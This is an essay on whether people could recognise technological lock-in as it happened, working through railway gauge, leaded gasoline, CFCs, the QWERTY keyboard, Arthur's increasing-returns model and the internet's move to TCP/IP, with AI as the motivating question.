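# Could people tell at the time when past technologies became locked in, and could they tell with AI?

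## What lock-in is and what it would take to notice it

A technology or arrangement is locked in when it persists because leaving it would take more money or effort than those able to leave will spend. Economists and historians have mostly identified lock-in afterwards, once the alternatives had gone. Whether people could have recognised it at the time is a separate question, but it now matters for artificial intelligence because companies, schools and governments are arranging their work around AI systems that are only a few years old.

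Most of the evidence comes from four older technologies. In 1981 engineers settled on an addressing scheme for the internet with room for about 4.3 billion addresses. They finished a larger replacement in the 1990s, but much of the world's traffic still depends on the old one. Power stations, pipelines and vehicles that run on coal, oil and gas last for decades, and their owners have good reason to keep using them for that long. American companies began selling gasoline with added lead, which stops engines knocking, in 1923 over the objections of public-health scientists, and some drivers were still buying it nearly a century later. Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), a family of stable, non-toxic gases, in refrigerators and spray cans for decades before two chemists worked out in 1974 that the gases would thin the ozone layer, which shields the earth's surface from ultraviolet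 light.

### The terms, tried on a railway track

Railway gauge, the distance between the two rails of a track, illustrates most of the vocabulary of lock-in. Over half of the world's railway routes use a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches. The economic historian Douglas Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, traces this gauge to the engineer George Stephenson, who knew it from horse-drawn coal tramways near Newcastle and kept using it in the 1820s. Engineers since then have usually favoured a wider gauge.

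Path dependence means that today's options depend on the order of past events as well as on present costs and wants. Railway gauge is a clear case, since a company laying a new line looks first at what the neighbouring lines use. The installed base is the equipment, users and habits already committed to a technology. For a railway, it includes the track, the wheels, the workshops and the habits of the people who run them. Reversal cost is the money, time, skill and agreement it would take to return to an alternative.

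Getting everyone to agree can be the largest obstacle to switching away from a technology. Puffert points out that none of the original railway equipment from Stephenson's day is still running, so nobody is still trying to earn back its price. The gauge has lasted because new wheels must fit the old track and new track must fit the old wheels, and railways almost never replace both at once. A line that converted alone would also cut itself off from its neighbours. Puffert adds that each new line on a common gauge makes that gauge more useful to the others, a feedback that the economist W. Brian Arthur modelled in 1989. Together these conditions can produce practical irreversibility, in which reversal is physically possible but costs more than the people involved at the time can or will pay. Practical irreversibility can end, as it did in 1886, when railways across the southern United States,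 after months of preparation, took about two days to move thousands of miles of track from a five-foot gauge to within half an inch of the standard one.

Path dependence also has a mathematical definition, which the economist Paul David (2000) gives in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*. A random process is ergodic if its long-run pattern of outcomes is the same wherever it starts, and path-dependent if it is not ergodic. David's simplest case is a process with two or more states that it never leaves once it enters them. Suppose that each year an undecided market tips to technology A with probability *p*, tips to technology B with probability *q*, and otherwise stays undecided. It will end in A with probability *p*/(*p* + *q*), after an average wait of 1/(*p* + *q*) years. With *p* at 10% and *q* at 5%, A wins two times in three and the wait averages under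 seven years. Someone in such a market could know that lock-in was coming, and roughly when, without knowing which technology would win.

Real technologies are rarely so permanently fixed, and writers differ over how much permanence the terms should imply. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats lock-in as a stricter form of path dependency, in which a past choice makes the alternatives inaccessible. *Momentum*, an essay on large technical systems, uses "path dependence" for a choice that cannot be reversed. Defining lock-in by the cost of switching avoids the dispute, since that cost can rise and fall. It also separates lock-in from harm. David insists that a path-dependent process need not end in an inefficient outcome, and a common railway gauge does a great deal of good. Persistence alone doesn't show lock-in either, because people keep many technologies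 they like. The test is whether they would switch if switching cost little.

### Use, damage, and the ability to do without

Nearly every country has now given up leaded gasoline and CFCs, so neither was locked in permanently. Calling a technology "locked in" means little without stating what became fixed, when, and for how long, because three different things can become fixed, often at different times.

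One is how long the technology was used. According to the historian Bill Kovarik in *ETHYL*, companies in the United States sold leaded gasoline under the "Ethyl" brand from 1923 to 1986.

The harm from a technology can outlast its use. A ban in 1986 did nothing for a child who breathed lead in 1950. CFCs can keep causing new damage after production stops because they stay in the atmosphere for decades. By the time chemists raised the alarm, some ozone loss was already unavoidable.

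People can sometimes still do without a technology after using it for a long time, but they can also lose that ability early. Refiners could always have raised the octane of gasoline with ethanol. Kovarik reports that a gallon needed about a pint and a half of ethanol to match the effect of three grams of the lead additive. American cities, by contrast, became dependent on cars as car use grew. As *Momentum* describes it, private cars led to remote suburbs and the dismantling of public transport, until the dense cities that buses and trolleys had once served well no longer existed to go back to. That dependence is a good part of why no ban on cars has followed the ban on leaded gasoline.

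If someone had asked a chemist in 1975 whether CFCs were locked in, the chemist should have given more than one answer. Spray cans could switch to other propellants quite soon, but no one could remove the CFCs already in the air.

### Putting a date on lock-in

Dating a lock-in means finding two dates. The first is the last cheap exit, the latest date at which people could have dropped the technology at low reversal cost. The second is the date by which reversal cost had become prohibitive, meaning that nobody able to abandon the technology would pay it. Lock-in set in somewhere between the two. For most technologies the evidence won't support a single year, so the date should be given as a range.

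*R*(*t*) is the cost of reversal in year *t*, and *W*(*t*) is the most that those able to leave would pay in that year. Once people have a reason to leave, the technology stays for as long as *R* is greater than *W*. *R* tends to rise with the installed base. *W* depends on who makes the decision and what they know, and it is near zero while nobody sees a reason to leave. If a technology's harm was discovered late, the historian's question is therefore partly hypothetical, because it concerns what leaving would have cost in 1930 and whether a government or industry that knew of the harm then would have paid. These estimates are rough, which is another reason to give ranges.

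The same two quantities explain how lock-in ends. A cheaper substitute lowers *R*. Better evidence of harm raises *W*, so a warning that people believe can end a lock-in even if costs have not fallen.

### When could contemporaries tell?

It is easy to find, for almost any technology that went wrong, somebody who said so at the start. That is too weak a standard. People at the time could tell that a technology was becoming locked in if four conditions held together:

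1. A signal existed at the time, in the form of a measurement, an observation or a sound argument.
2. Someone outside the interested parties could see it.
3. An observer could distinguish it from a false alarm, a warning of harm or lock-in that did not come true.
4. It came while somebody still had the power to act.

Warnings about leaded gasoline are easy to find. The European Environment Agency's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* recounts how Yandell Henderson, a professor of physiology at Yale, told a conference in the 1920s that lead was as serious a menace to public health as infectious disease, and that conditions would worsen "so gradually" and poisoning would develop stealthily. Much of that is a warning about harm, and only the part about gradualness bears on lock-in, because a harm that arrives slowly gives the installed base time to grow. The two kinds of warning are easy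 to confuse, and a record full of warnings about harm may contain hardly any about a technology becoming hard to abandon.

Outsiders cannot get the knowledge they need when too few people have it. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling describe how a single expert can dominate a field so thoroughly that nobody else is in a position to check their claims. They call this the "Kehoe" problem, after the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings led to a mistaken threshold for safe exposure.

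People can notice lock-in only if they can tell a signal from a false alarm. Hindsight bias, the habit of finding a known outcome obvious, makes this the easiest condition for historians to overlook. The historian of technology Thomas Hughes (1991) offers a small corrective in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*. In the late nineteenth century, sports cyclists, tourists, women and elderly men wanted different things from a bicycle, and makers offered each group different machines. Contemporaries had no clear idea which designs would survive.

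People can lack the power to act even when every other condition is met. Hughes reports that early in the twentieth century greater London had 65 electric utilities, 70 generating stations, 49 types of supply system and 10 frequencies, with high costs and low use. British electrical engineers understood the cause. Parliament had tied electricity supply to parish and county boundaries, and the engineers' professional institution complained that most of those boundaries were of "medieval ecclesiastical origin". But the engineers did not make the law, and Parliament had some reason to discount what they said because they had an interest in the outcome.

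### Collingridge's dilemma and technological momentum

David Collingridge, a technology policy researcher at the University of Aston in Birmingham, made the well-known argument in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that these conditions will seldom hold together. Early in a technology's life, he argued, society can still control it but knows too little about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". He had supervised a thesis on taking lead out of gasoline (McEvoy, 1979). Langdon Winner, a political theorist, reached much the same view in 1980. In a passage quoted in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), he wrote that choice is widest when people first introduce a technique, and that after the initial commitments "the original flexibility vanishes for all practical purposes".

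The dilemma has an information half and a power half, and one can hold without the other. The information half concerns *W*, which stays low because nobody will pay to leave a technology without a reason, and the reasons arrive late. The power half concerns *R*, which has grown by then, and the people and firms that now have a stake in staying. In effect, Collingridge claims that *W* rises too slowly to catch up with *R*.

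In *Networks of Power* (1983), a study of electrification in Western societies between 1880 and 1930, Hughes gave a historian's version of the power half, which he called technological momentum. A large system gathers a mass of machines and structures, and around them business concerns, government agencies, professional societies and schools, which all have "a perceptible rate of growth or velocity". The blog essay *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) describes the mass as engineers with specialised knowledge, factories that make the special parts, and banks and investors with money in the plant. Momentum differs from Collingridge's entrenchment mainly in emphasis. Hughes looked at growth and direction, while Collingridge looked at how hard it is to correct a technology, and a system can have plenty of momentum before anyone finds anything to correct.

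Technological systems can also lose momentum. Sovacool, Lovell and Ting (2018), in *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline*, note that Hughes thought breaking that momentum took something on the scale of a war, while the historian Richard Hirsh gave more credit to social and regulatory movements that coincide with technical change. They add later phases to Hughes's scheme, when a mature system adapts, faces challenges to its control and then declines, as electric streetcars did in the United States and coal did in Britain.

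*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law-review article, suggests that the dilemma is weaker than its usual phrasing. It examines the two halves separately against some forty years of environmental and safety regulation. The information half often fails because a new technology can do harm through a familiar mechanism. Regulators who understand what combustion puts into the air do not need to wait for each new engine to learn what it will emit. The power half is less severe where the risk is concentrated in a few facilities with competent operators, as with nuclear reactors. Regulation commonly lagged behind the technology and then caught up, which works only if the environment does not suddenly collapse or change irreversibly in the meantime. The article's findings therefore offer little reassurance about damage that accumulates. The article also finds risks harder to manage when the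 causal mechanism is new, when the outcome depends on how people respond to the technology, or when the capability is diffuse and hard to define. AI fits at least the last two descriptions.

Collingridge did not think the dilemma was hopeless, as *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation* (2025) points out. He advised choosing technologies that are cheap to correct instead of trying to foresee harms. Genus and Stirling, who find that writers cite the dilemma far more than they engage with the rest of his work, explain that he used the term "control cost" for the cost of remedying a mistaken decision, which is close to reversal cost. He listed signs that this cost will be high: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He tested these signs on high-rise housing, nuclear power, irrigation schemes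 and the space shuttle.

These signs help with detection because an engineer can read them off a design before anybody knows whether the technology does harm. An engineer using them would have flagged a coal-fired power station on the drawing board. The same engineer would have missed the internet's addressing scheme, which is a few pages of specification, and probably leaded gasoline, whose additive went in by the gram. Both became hard to abandon because people and machines had come to rely on them, rather than because of anything in the technology itself.

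## Increasing returns: how one technology shuts out its rivals

A technology can be cheap, small and simple and still become very hard to give up, if each person who adopts it makes it more attractive to the next. Economists call this increasing returns. Makers may learn to build a product better as they sell more of it, or users may gain directly from one another, as a typist does when every office has the keyboard she trained on. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, showed how this feedback can let one technology take a whole market by chance. The working paper grew into a 1989 journal article, which has more than 13,000 citations, according to the social scientist Scott Page in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*.

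Arthur's simplest illustration is an island where everybody gets a car at about the same time and no law sets which side of the road to use. At first drivers go left or right at random. Once one side gets far enough ahead, keeping to the other becomes dangerous, and soon everybody drives on the same side. Nobody could have predicted which side, and a chance event such as a dog running into the road might have settled it.

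### How the model works

In Arthur's model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an outmoded one. Buyers come to the market one at a time, as their old equipment wears out. They can't put off choosing, and each keeps what they choose. Nobody owns either technology, so no seller can cut prices to build up a following.

In Arthur's model, half the buyers are R-types, who naturally prefer technology A, and half are S-types, who prefer B. A buyer's benefit from a technology has a fixed part, which reflects taste or circumstances, and a part that grows with the number of people already using it. Arthur imagines an observer who knows all of this except the order in which the buyers will arrive, so to the observer the next buyer is equally likely to be an R or an S. Arthur's "historical small events" are those too small for the observer to notice, such as whose old machine breaks first.

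A's lead is the number of A users minus the number of B users. While neither technology is far ahead, every R-type buys A and every S-type buys B, so the lead follows a random walk, moving up or down by one with equal probability. If A's lead grows large enough, S-types do better with A despite their taste for B. From then on both types buy A and the lead can only grow. The same happens in B's favour if B gets far enough ahead. These two limits are called absorbing barriers because a walk that reaches one never comes back.

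A fair random walk between two such barriers is certain to reach one of them eventually. As in David's example of an undecided market, an observer can therefore be sure that one technology will win without knowing which. Here, that is because the winner depends on the order in which buyers arrive. This result depends on increasing returns. If popularity made a technology less attractive, for instance by driving up the price of its materials, buyers would drift back towards whichever was behind, and the market would settle at an even split whatever the order of arrival.

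### A worked example

Puffert illustrates the model with numbers adapted from the 1989 article. An R-type gets 10 + 0.1*n* from A and 8 + 0.1*n* from B, where *n* is the number of people already using that technology. An S-type gets 8 + 0.1*n* from A and 10 + 0.1*n* from B. An S-type therefore chooses A when 8 + 0.1*n*ₐ is greater than 10 + 0.1*n*ᵦ, that is, when A leads by more than 20 users. At a lead of exactly 20 the S-type is indifferent, so if indifferent buyers choose the technology they naturally prefer, the market locks in at a lead of 21.

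We can work out how long that takes on average from the square of the lead. If the lead is *d*, the next buyer makes it *d* + 1 or *d* − 1, and the average of the two squares is *d*² + 1, so the square grows by one per buyer on average. When the lead first reaches a barrier, its square is 21 × 21 = 441, so the average wait is 441 buyers. (In *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, indifferent buyers choose at random, which lowers the average to about 414.) If A reaches its barrier at the 441st buyer, it has 231 users against B's 210, or 52.4% of the market.

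The table follows one such market. Its last column gives the subsidy that would persuade S-types to go on buying B.

| Buyers so far | A | B | A's share | A's lead | Subsidy needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 80% | 6 | none |
| 441 | 231 | 210 | 52% | 21 | just over 0.1 |
| 525 | 315 | 210 | 60% | 105 | just over 8.5 |
| 630 | 420 | 210 | 67% | 210 | just over 19 |

Market share is a very poor guide to whether a technology has locked in. After ten buyers A seems to dominate, but its chance of winning from a lead of 6 is only 27 in 42, or 64%. After 441 buyers the market looks evenly divided, but the contest is already over. Someone who waited for A to reach two-thirds of the market before raising an alarm would be 189 buyers late. By then the price of winning back a single S-type would have risen from 0.1 at lock-in to 19, almost twice what the first buyer got from the technology.

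Only someone who knows the payoffs can tell exactly when lock-in happens by comparing the lead with the barrier. The barrier is the strength of buyers' tastes divided by the benefit each extra user brings (here 2 ÷ 0.1). In a real market, an observer would have to estimate both. It may be easier to watch who is buying what, because lock-in begins when people who would rather have B start choosing A. Even an observer who cannot tell the types of buyer apart could look for a long run of A purchases, since the chance that the next fifteen buyers all choose A in an open market is about one in 33,000.

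Arthur concluded that a government that knows which technology it wants should favor it at the outset, because marginal subsidies and taxes have no effect once the process has locked in. He also described markets that don't lock in. Two technologies can coexist if the gains from experience run out, and two kinds of cotton-spinning machine shared their market until the 1920s because they suited different grades of cotton. He suspected that gasoline cars had beaten steam cars because of a small early lead, but he left open how much of the real economy his model describes.

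### Who knew what

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis thought that the model described very little of it. *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* sorts path dependence into three degrees according to whether it did any harm and what people knew at the time. In first-degree path dependence, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm, because the path was as good as any other. In second-degree path dependence, the choice turns out to be inferior, but nobody could have known that when they made it. People may regret the result, but Liebowitz and Margolis do not call it inefficient. In third-degree path dependence, a better outcome was known and achievable, then or later, and people still failed to reach it.

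Liebowitz and Margolis criticized another example from the 1989 article, in which all buyers are alike. With *n* existing users, A is worth 10 + 0.1*n* to a buyer and B is worth 4 + 0.3*n*. The first buyer takes A, since 10 beats 4, and so does everyone after, although with more than thirty users B would be worth more than A with the same number. Liebowitz and Margolis asked who would know these values. If every buyer knows them and expects a large market, they can all choose B from the start. If nobody knows them, the mistake is second-degree at worst. An avoidable error occurs only if somebody knows that B is better but cannot profit from knowing it. The owner of B, for example, could profit by selling it below cost to the first buyers and making the money back later.

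This is a serious objection to the idea that contemporaries could often have seen a harmful lock-in coming. Liebowitz and Margolis would say that if they could see it, one of them had a reason to stop it. The argument is strongest where somebody owns the losing technology. Home video recorders are their main case. Sony's Betamax had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. Then in the summer of 1977 RCA began selling machines in the rival VHS format, which could record for longer, and within months VHS was outselling Betamax. Anyone who had taken Sony's early share as a sign of lock-in would have been wrong. The argument is weaker for something nobody owns, such as a railway gauge or a keyboard layout, and Arthur had assumed that his technologies were open to all.

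The keyboard became the test case for lock-in. Christopher Sholes arranged the letters in the 1870s partly to stop the type bars on an early machine from jamming. In Paul David's 1985 account, typing schools happened to teach eight-finger touch typing first on this layout, known as QWERTY. Offices bought QWERTY machines because trained typists could use them, which gave new typists a reason to learn QWERTY. August Dvorak's rival layout of 1932 was never widely adopted, though David repeated a claim that a typist who switched to it would recover the cost of retraining within ten days.

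Liebowitz and Margolis argued that the trials behind the more dramatic claims for the Dvorak keyboard were badly flawed, and that ergonomic studies found an advantage of only 2% to 6%. Arthur had repeated a figure of 35% in 1983, and Puffert reports that the ergonomist Donald Norman puts it at about 10%. Liebowitz and Margolis also showed that typists on keyboards other than QWERTY had won well-known speed contests. But Puffert points out that they never showed that the makers of those other typewriters offered training, so David's account of how QWERTY won holds up better than his account of how much efficiency was lost.

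David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, replied that the sceptics had misplaced the burden of proof. Economic theory gives no reason to expect markets with increasing returns to pick the best technology, so anyone who says they did should have to show it. The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey had asked why an insurance company with 3,000 typists had not yet found it profitable to switch. David called this circular, because it assumes the market would have corrected its own failure. He added that comparing keyboards today leaves out what typists lost on manual machines over the decades and what people spent on making the best of the layout they had. That is a fair point about method, but he did not estimate the total.

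Both sides could accept that the keyboard is locked in, in the sense that people would probably adopt a slightly faster layout if switching took no time or money. They disagree about whether anyone has lost much. For the keyboard, the loss seems small, and no one would pay much to switch.

British coal transport is a stronger example of an avoidable mistake. Until after the Second World War the railways carried coal in very small wagons, many of them in poor repair, which the economist Thorstein Veblen ridiculed in 1915. According to research by Peter Scott that Puffert summarises, larger modern wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56%, with a return to society of about 24%. But thousands of wagons belonged to the collieries, regulation protected their owners, and a railway would have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone. The wagons were replaced only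 after the state had taken over both the mines and the railways. Veblen had recognised the lock-in some thirty years before it ended, but he had no power to change it. The railways had some power, but they would have paid to replace the wagons without getting enough of the gain. Liebowitz and Margolis could still reply that Scott didn't count the cost of changing the ownership rules.

### When lock-in fails, and what breaks it

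In Arthur's model, buyers know exactly how many people use each technology and act on the slightest advantage. Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar (2010), in *Competing Technologies*, changed both assumptions in computer simulations with 10,000 buyers. In their basic version, the barrier was a lead of just over 60 buyers, and the markets locked in as Arthur predicted. When they halved the benefit of each extra user, the barrier rose to about 120, and many markets were still open at the end of the run. The shortcut used above gives the same result, since a walk takes on average 121 × 121, or about 14,600, buyers to get that far, which is more than the 10,000 in the simulation.

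They then assumed that buyers could not see a lead smaller than 5% of the market and followed their own taste until the lead reached that size. Lock-in disappeared in nine runs out of ten. A random lead grows roughly with the square root of the number of buyers, while 5% of the market grows in proportion to that number, so a lead too small to notice early on will probably stay too small to notice. The result was much the same when buyers could see the lead but would not give up their favourite for a gain of less than 5%.

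Lock-in is harder to detect because the point at which a market locks in depends partly on what buyers can see. Publishing accurate adoption figures could therefore help to lock in a market that had stayed open because buyers lacked that information.

Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar also tried to break a lock-in after it had happened. They waited until A had two-thirds of a market of more than 2,000 buyers, then made B ten times as attractive in itself and A ten times less so. No lock-in gave way, though hundredfold changes did reverse it. When A reaches two-thirds of the market in a typical run, it leads by around 1,800 buyers. That lead adds about 18 to A's appeal for the next buyer, while the improved B's own appeal to an S-type is only 8. Removing the benefit of other users altogether for the S-types worked better and tended to bring back competition. If each technology had its own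 network benefit, halving A's was enough for B to take over the market.

So a better product may not free a locked-in market, but a change in how much users depend on one another sometimes will. Dolfsma and Leydesdorff (2009) reach a similar view from a more abstract model in *Lock-in & Break-out from Technological Trajectories*. They argue that a market and a technology that have come to support each other can stay fixed indefinitely unless a third force, such as a political decision, acts on both.

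### Railway gauge: builders who understood

Railway gauge is a better test of these ideas than the keyboard because many countries built railways separately. It also lets us check whether the people involved understood the feedback, and many did. Klein (2010), in *Lock-In, Path Dependence, and Efficiency*, quotes Dan Bogart's review of Puffert's book on gauge, which concludes that railway builders knew each line built to a gauge made the next more likely to use it, and tried to lock in the gauge they wanted. Puffert (2001), in *Path Dependence in Spatial Networks*, describes two North American cases in which companies chose an unusual gauge partly because it was unusual, hoping to control their region's traffic. As long-distance trade grew, the unusual gauge did more to keep traffic out.

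Builders mostly lacked foresight about how far railways would reach. Early lines served local needs, and hardly anyone expected them to join up. The grand duchy of Baden, in Germany, seems to have been an exception. It chose a broad gauge, tried to persuade its neighbours to do the same, failed, and converted its lines in 1854–55 while it still had few of them. Spain and Russia had little traffic with the rest of Europe at first, and by the time their different gauges became a nuisance, their networks were too large to convert cheaply. Spain has not converted because of the estimated $5 billion cost, but during routine maintenance it has been laying sleepers that fit either gauge, which will make a later conversion cheaper.

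Puffert simulated the process on a grid of 256 local lines, where each builder weighed the engineer's preferred gauge against the value of connecting with neighbouring lines. About 79% of 1,600 runs ended with a single gauge. In one experiment, all the early lines used a broad gauge, and then every later builder strongly preferred a narrow one. The narrow gauge spread widely if this change came after 64 lines, but not if it came after 72. All existing lines used the broad gauge in both cases, but 25% of the network had been built in the first and 28% in the second. This puts the last easy chance to switch within a very narrow range, but the result comes from a model that could be rerun, unlike real history.

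### The Gauge Commission

Isambard Kingdom Brunel gave the Great Western Railway a gauge of seven feet in the 1830s because he expected it to allow greater speed, power and stability. He thought the company's territory would be largely self-contained. He did see the feedback from other railways' choices, and admitted in 1838 that a different gauge amounted to "a prohibition" on almost any railway running north from London, where other lines already used Stephenson's. In 1845 the British government appointed commissioners to decide whether the country should have one gauge. The Spectator printed their report the following year in *Uniformity of Gauge*.

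The commissioners began with the installed base, 1,901 miles of Stephenson's gauge, which they called narrow, and 274 miles of broad. They found ten accidents on the narrow lines and three on the broad in which a train had left the rails for reasons that might have to do with gauge. The broad gauge had about twice as many per mile of track, but its trains were faster and its accidents less deadly, and the commissioners decided that neither gauge was safer. They also examined a claim by the Great Western's Daniel Gooch that his company moved its passenger trains at half the cost per ton of a narrow-gauge rival. Gooch's tons included the carriages. By the commissioners' figures, a broad-gauge train carried about 47 passengers on average, against about 85 on the London and Birmingham line, so much of the weight it moved was the train itself.

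The commissioners' most useful evidence came from Gloucester, then the only place where the two gauges met. They watched men there move goods from one set of waggons to the other and concluded that the method would never cope with heavy traffic. They rejected every device inventors offered, including wheels that slid along their axles and loose boxes that a crane could lift from one truck to another. The gauges would meet in more places as the networks spread, and the commissioners called a break of gauge "a very serious evil". They could recognise the problem early because they had seen it in one town before it spread to many.

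Brunel told the commissioners that a uniform gauge would do harm, because the country owed its express trains to competition between the gauges. They accepted that the broad gauge had some merits but did not think them great enough to prefer it. There was also much more narrow-gauge track, so converting the broad lines would be cheaper. The Spectator gave an estimate of £1,080,000 for converting every broad-gauge line, including engines and carriages. At the same rate per mile, converting the narrow lines would have cost about £7.5 million, and probably more, because a wider railway needs wider tunnels.

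They had seen the problem in time, but Parliament acted on only part of it. A motion in June 1846, recorded in Hansard's *Railways*, proposed the narrow gauge for all new lines except those south of the London to Bristol route and a few short branches. The law that followed restricted the spread of the broad gauge but left existing track alone. The Great Western laid a third rail on its busiest routes so that both kinds of train could use them, and did not finish converting until 1892.

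Australia made the same mistake a few years after the commissioners reported. New South Wales persuaded Victoria and South Australia to join it in building to a gauge of 5 feet 3 inches, then changed its chief engineer and switched to Stephenson's gauge. Victoria had already ordered its equipment and asked the British colonial authorities to intervene, but they refused on the principle of laissez-faire. Puffert reports that fixing the mismatch would have cost between £15,000 and £20,000 in 1853, when the lines were still far from meeting. The estimate had risen to £2.4 million by 1897 and £12.1 million by 1913. The separate governments argued for decades over how to split the cost, and Victoria and South Australia converted their most important routes only in the 1990s.

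## Compatibility: how the internet's protocols became fixed

A protocol is a set of rules that two computers must both follow to exchange data, much as two railways must share a gauge to exchange wagons. The internet developed around two protocols. The Internet Protocol (IP) gives each machine a numerical address and moves data between addresses in small blocks called packets. The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) works at the two ends of a connection, where it puts packets back in order and resends any that go missing. Together they are called TCP/IP.

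A computer with its own protocol cannot communicate with any other, whereas a railway with its own gauge can still carry local traffic. A network of 300 machines has 44,850 possible pairs, but if the machines split evenly between two incompatible protocols, only 22,350 of those pairs can exchange data. Increasing returns are therefore unusually strong in computer networks, and users' tastes matter little.

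### The switch of 1 January 1983

The internet has completely changed its basic protocol only once, when the network was tiny. From 1969 the US Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, built the ARPANET to link the computers of researchers it funded. Its original protocol, NCP, could not handle the radio and satellite networks that ARPA also funded, so work began in 1973 on what became TCP/IP. Postel (1981), in *NCP/TCP Transition Plan*, gave every site until 1 January 1983 to change over. He expected the network to grow from 200 computers to 250 by then.

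Postel also estimated how awkward the transition year would be. A machine with only NCP could reach a machine with only TCP through a relay, a computer that ran both. As a rough measure of the load on the relays, he multiplied the number of NCP-only machines by the number of TCP-only ones. He projected a peak of 3,825 in September 1982, with 85 machines of one kind and 45 of the other. If the original 200 machines had split evenly between the two protocols, the figure would have been 10,000. The projected peak was lower mostly because some machines would run both protocols and need no relay. Postel called the exercise speculative, but the same arithmetic applied to the next big change, which had no deadline.

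Vint Cerf, who ran ARPA's internet programme, recalled in Cerf (2009), *NCP to TCP/IP Transition*, that he spent almost five years getting TCP/IP written for as many operating systems as possible before he pushed for a compulsory date, after which sites had to change "or drop off the net". ARPA could enforce the date by having the network block NCP traffic, and it rehearsed doing so. Notices to staff at Carnegie Mellon University, preserved in the *Arpanet Protocol Thread*, warned of a four-hour cutoff on 1 October 1982 and a 48-hour one starting on 13 December. Cerf remembered two cutoffs that year, but Dan Lynch, who managed the conversion, remembered more, including a three-day one around Thanksgiving, according to History of Computer Communications' *TCP/IP and XNS 1981*.

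Even so, most sites were late. On 7 December 1982, Smallberg tried to log in over TCP to all 315 machines in the network's directory, and 83 accepted (Smallberg 1982, *Who Talks TCP?*). He repeated the test seven weeks after the deadline, and 190 of 325 accepted (Smallberg 1983, *Who Talks TCP?*). Excluding machines that were switched off or broken, the share that accepted rose from about a third to nearly three-quarters. On 23 December 1982, Carnegie Mellon had reasonably stable TCP connections with only five other sites, and its staff expected months of poor service.

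So the famous one-day switch was a one-day cutoff followed by months of repairs. It worked because a single sponsor paid for the network and much of the new software, and could disconnect anyone who refused. Internet News' *30 Years of TCP/IP Dominance Began with a Deadline* (2013) describes it as something "we could never do today", because only about 400 machines had to be converted then. Smallberg's directories suggest even fewer. By mid-1992 the internet had about a million machines, most of which did not depend on ARPA.

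### An address chosen for an experiment

Everyone who converted in 1983 also adopted IP's 32-bit addresses, which have a limit of about 4.3 billion (2³²). Cerf has often said that he chose the length for a trial. In *IPv4 address size debate* (Cerf, 2009), he wrote that he had expected to design a production version if the experiment succeeded, but that "we sort of neglected that step". In a talk transcribed as *Vint Cerf on the Origins of 32-bit IP Addressing*, he added that engineers had argued for a year over 32 bits, 128 bits or a variable length, and that he was paying for the work and wanted progress.

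Someone else who was in the room in 1977 also remembered an argument, with Postel and a colleague, Danny Cohen, pressing for variable-length addresses. But in that account Cerf's case for a fixed length rested on what the Defense Department might accept, which suggests that he already had real use in mind. Fixed lengths also made packets quicker to process. These are all recollections from decades later. The department certainly published IP and TCP as its own standards in 1980, more than two years before the switch, so by then the protocols were no longer only an experiment.

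Some people had also noticed the problem by 1980. Ross Callon, a network engineer, recalled in *When did "32" bits for IP register as "not enough"?* (2019) that in 1980 the contractor BBN and the National Bureau of Standards, the US government's standards agency, proposed a version of IP with 64-bit addresses and almost nothing else changed. Callon later learned that somebody had told Cerf much the same thing at about the same time.

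The last chance to move beyond 32-bit addresses without much extra work therefore came between 1980 and the end of 1982, when every site was rewriting its network software anyway. A proposal existed, people outside ARPA had seen it, and Cerf had the power to act. But the third condition was not met, because nobody could tell whether the concern behind the proposal was a false alarm. With 315 machines on the network, there were more than 13 million addresses for each. Cerf thought that even the Defense Department "doesn't need 4.3 billion of anything", which was reasonable on the evidence of 1982.

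### The official standard that lost

For the next ten years, most governments expected TCP/IP to disappear. From 1978 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) worked on a rival family of protocols, Open Systems Interconnection (OSI). Its supporters wanted computers from different makers to communicate without leaving IBM or the state telephone monopolies in charge. The historian Andrew Russell writes in IEEE Spectrum's *OSI* that computer companies, telephone companies and governments on three continents had joined the effort by the mid-1980s, and that worldwide adoption "appeared inevitable".

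The fullest statement of that expectation is the National Research Council's *Transport Protocols for Department of Defense Data Networks* (1985). The Defense Department and the National Bureau of Standards had backed incompatible protocols, and asked an expert committee to settle the choice. The committee, whose members came from universities and from companies including IBM, Digital Equipment and Honeywell, compared TCP with its OSI counterpart, TP-4, and found that they did essentially the same job. It unanimously recommended that the department adopt TP-4 alongside TCP and move towards using TP-4 alone. Members disagreed only on whether to begin at once or after a demonstration of up to eighteen months.

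The committee based this advice on a forecast that American demand for TP-4 would far exceed demand for TCP whatever the department did. It expected demand for TCP to "disappear" in the United States if the department converted, and to be small abroad in any case. It also expected commercial products to save the department between 30% and 80%.

The committee also understood lock-in. It noted that the department's investment in TCP networks would grow by 50% to 100% in the next eighteen months. If the move to TP-4 waited several years, nearly all the military networks of the late 1980s would use TCP, and converting them in a hurry would be very expensive. The committee was right about the mechanism and estimated the timing well, but it thought the department would be trapped on a minority protocol, when the rest of the world was about to adopt TCP too.

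The committee had evidence in favor of each protocol. TCP had been running across the ARPANET since 1983, with about sixty connected networks and hundreds of machines. TP-4 had not yet run in any large working system. More than twenty companies had said they would support TP-4, but most had announced no product or date. French and German government tenders required support for ISO protocols, but bidders only had to state that they would provide it. The committee gave more weight to these intentions than to the existing use of TCP, partly because it regarded the Defense Department as a small part of the market.

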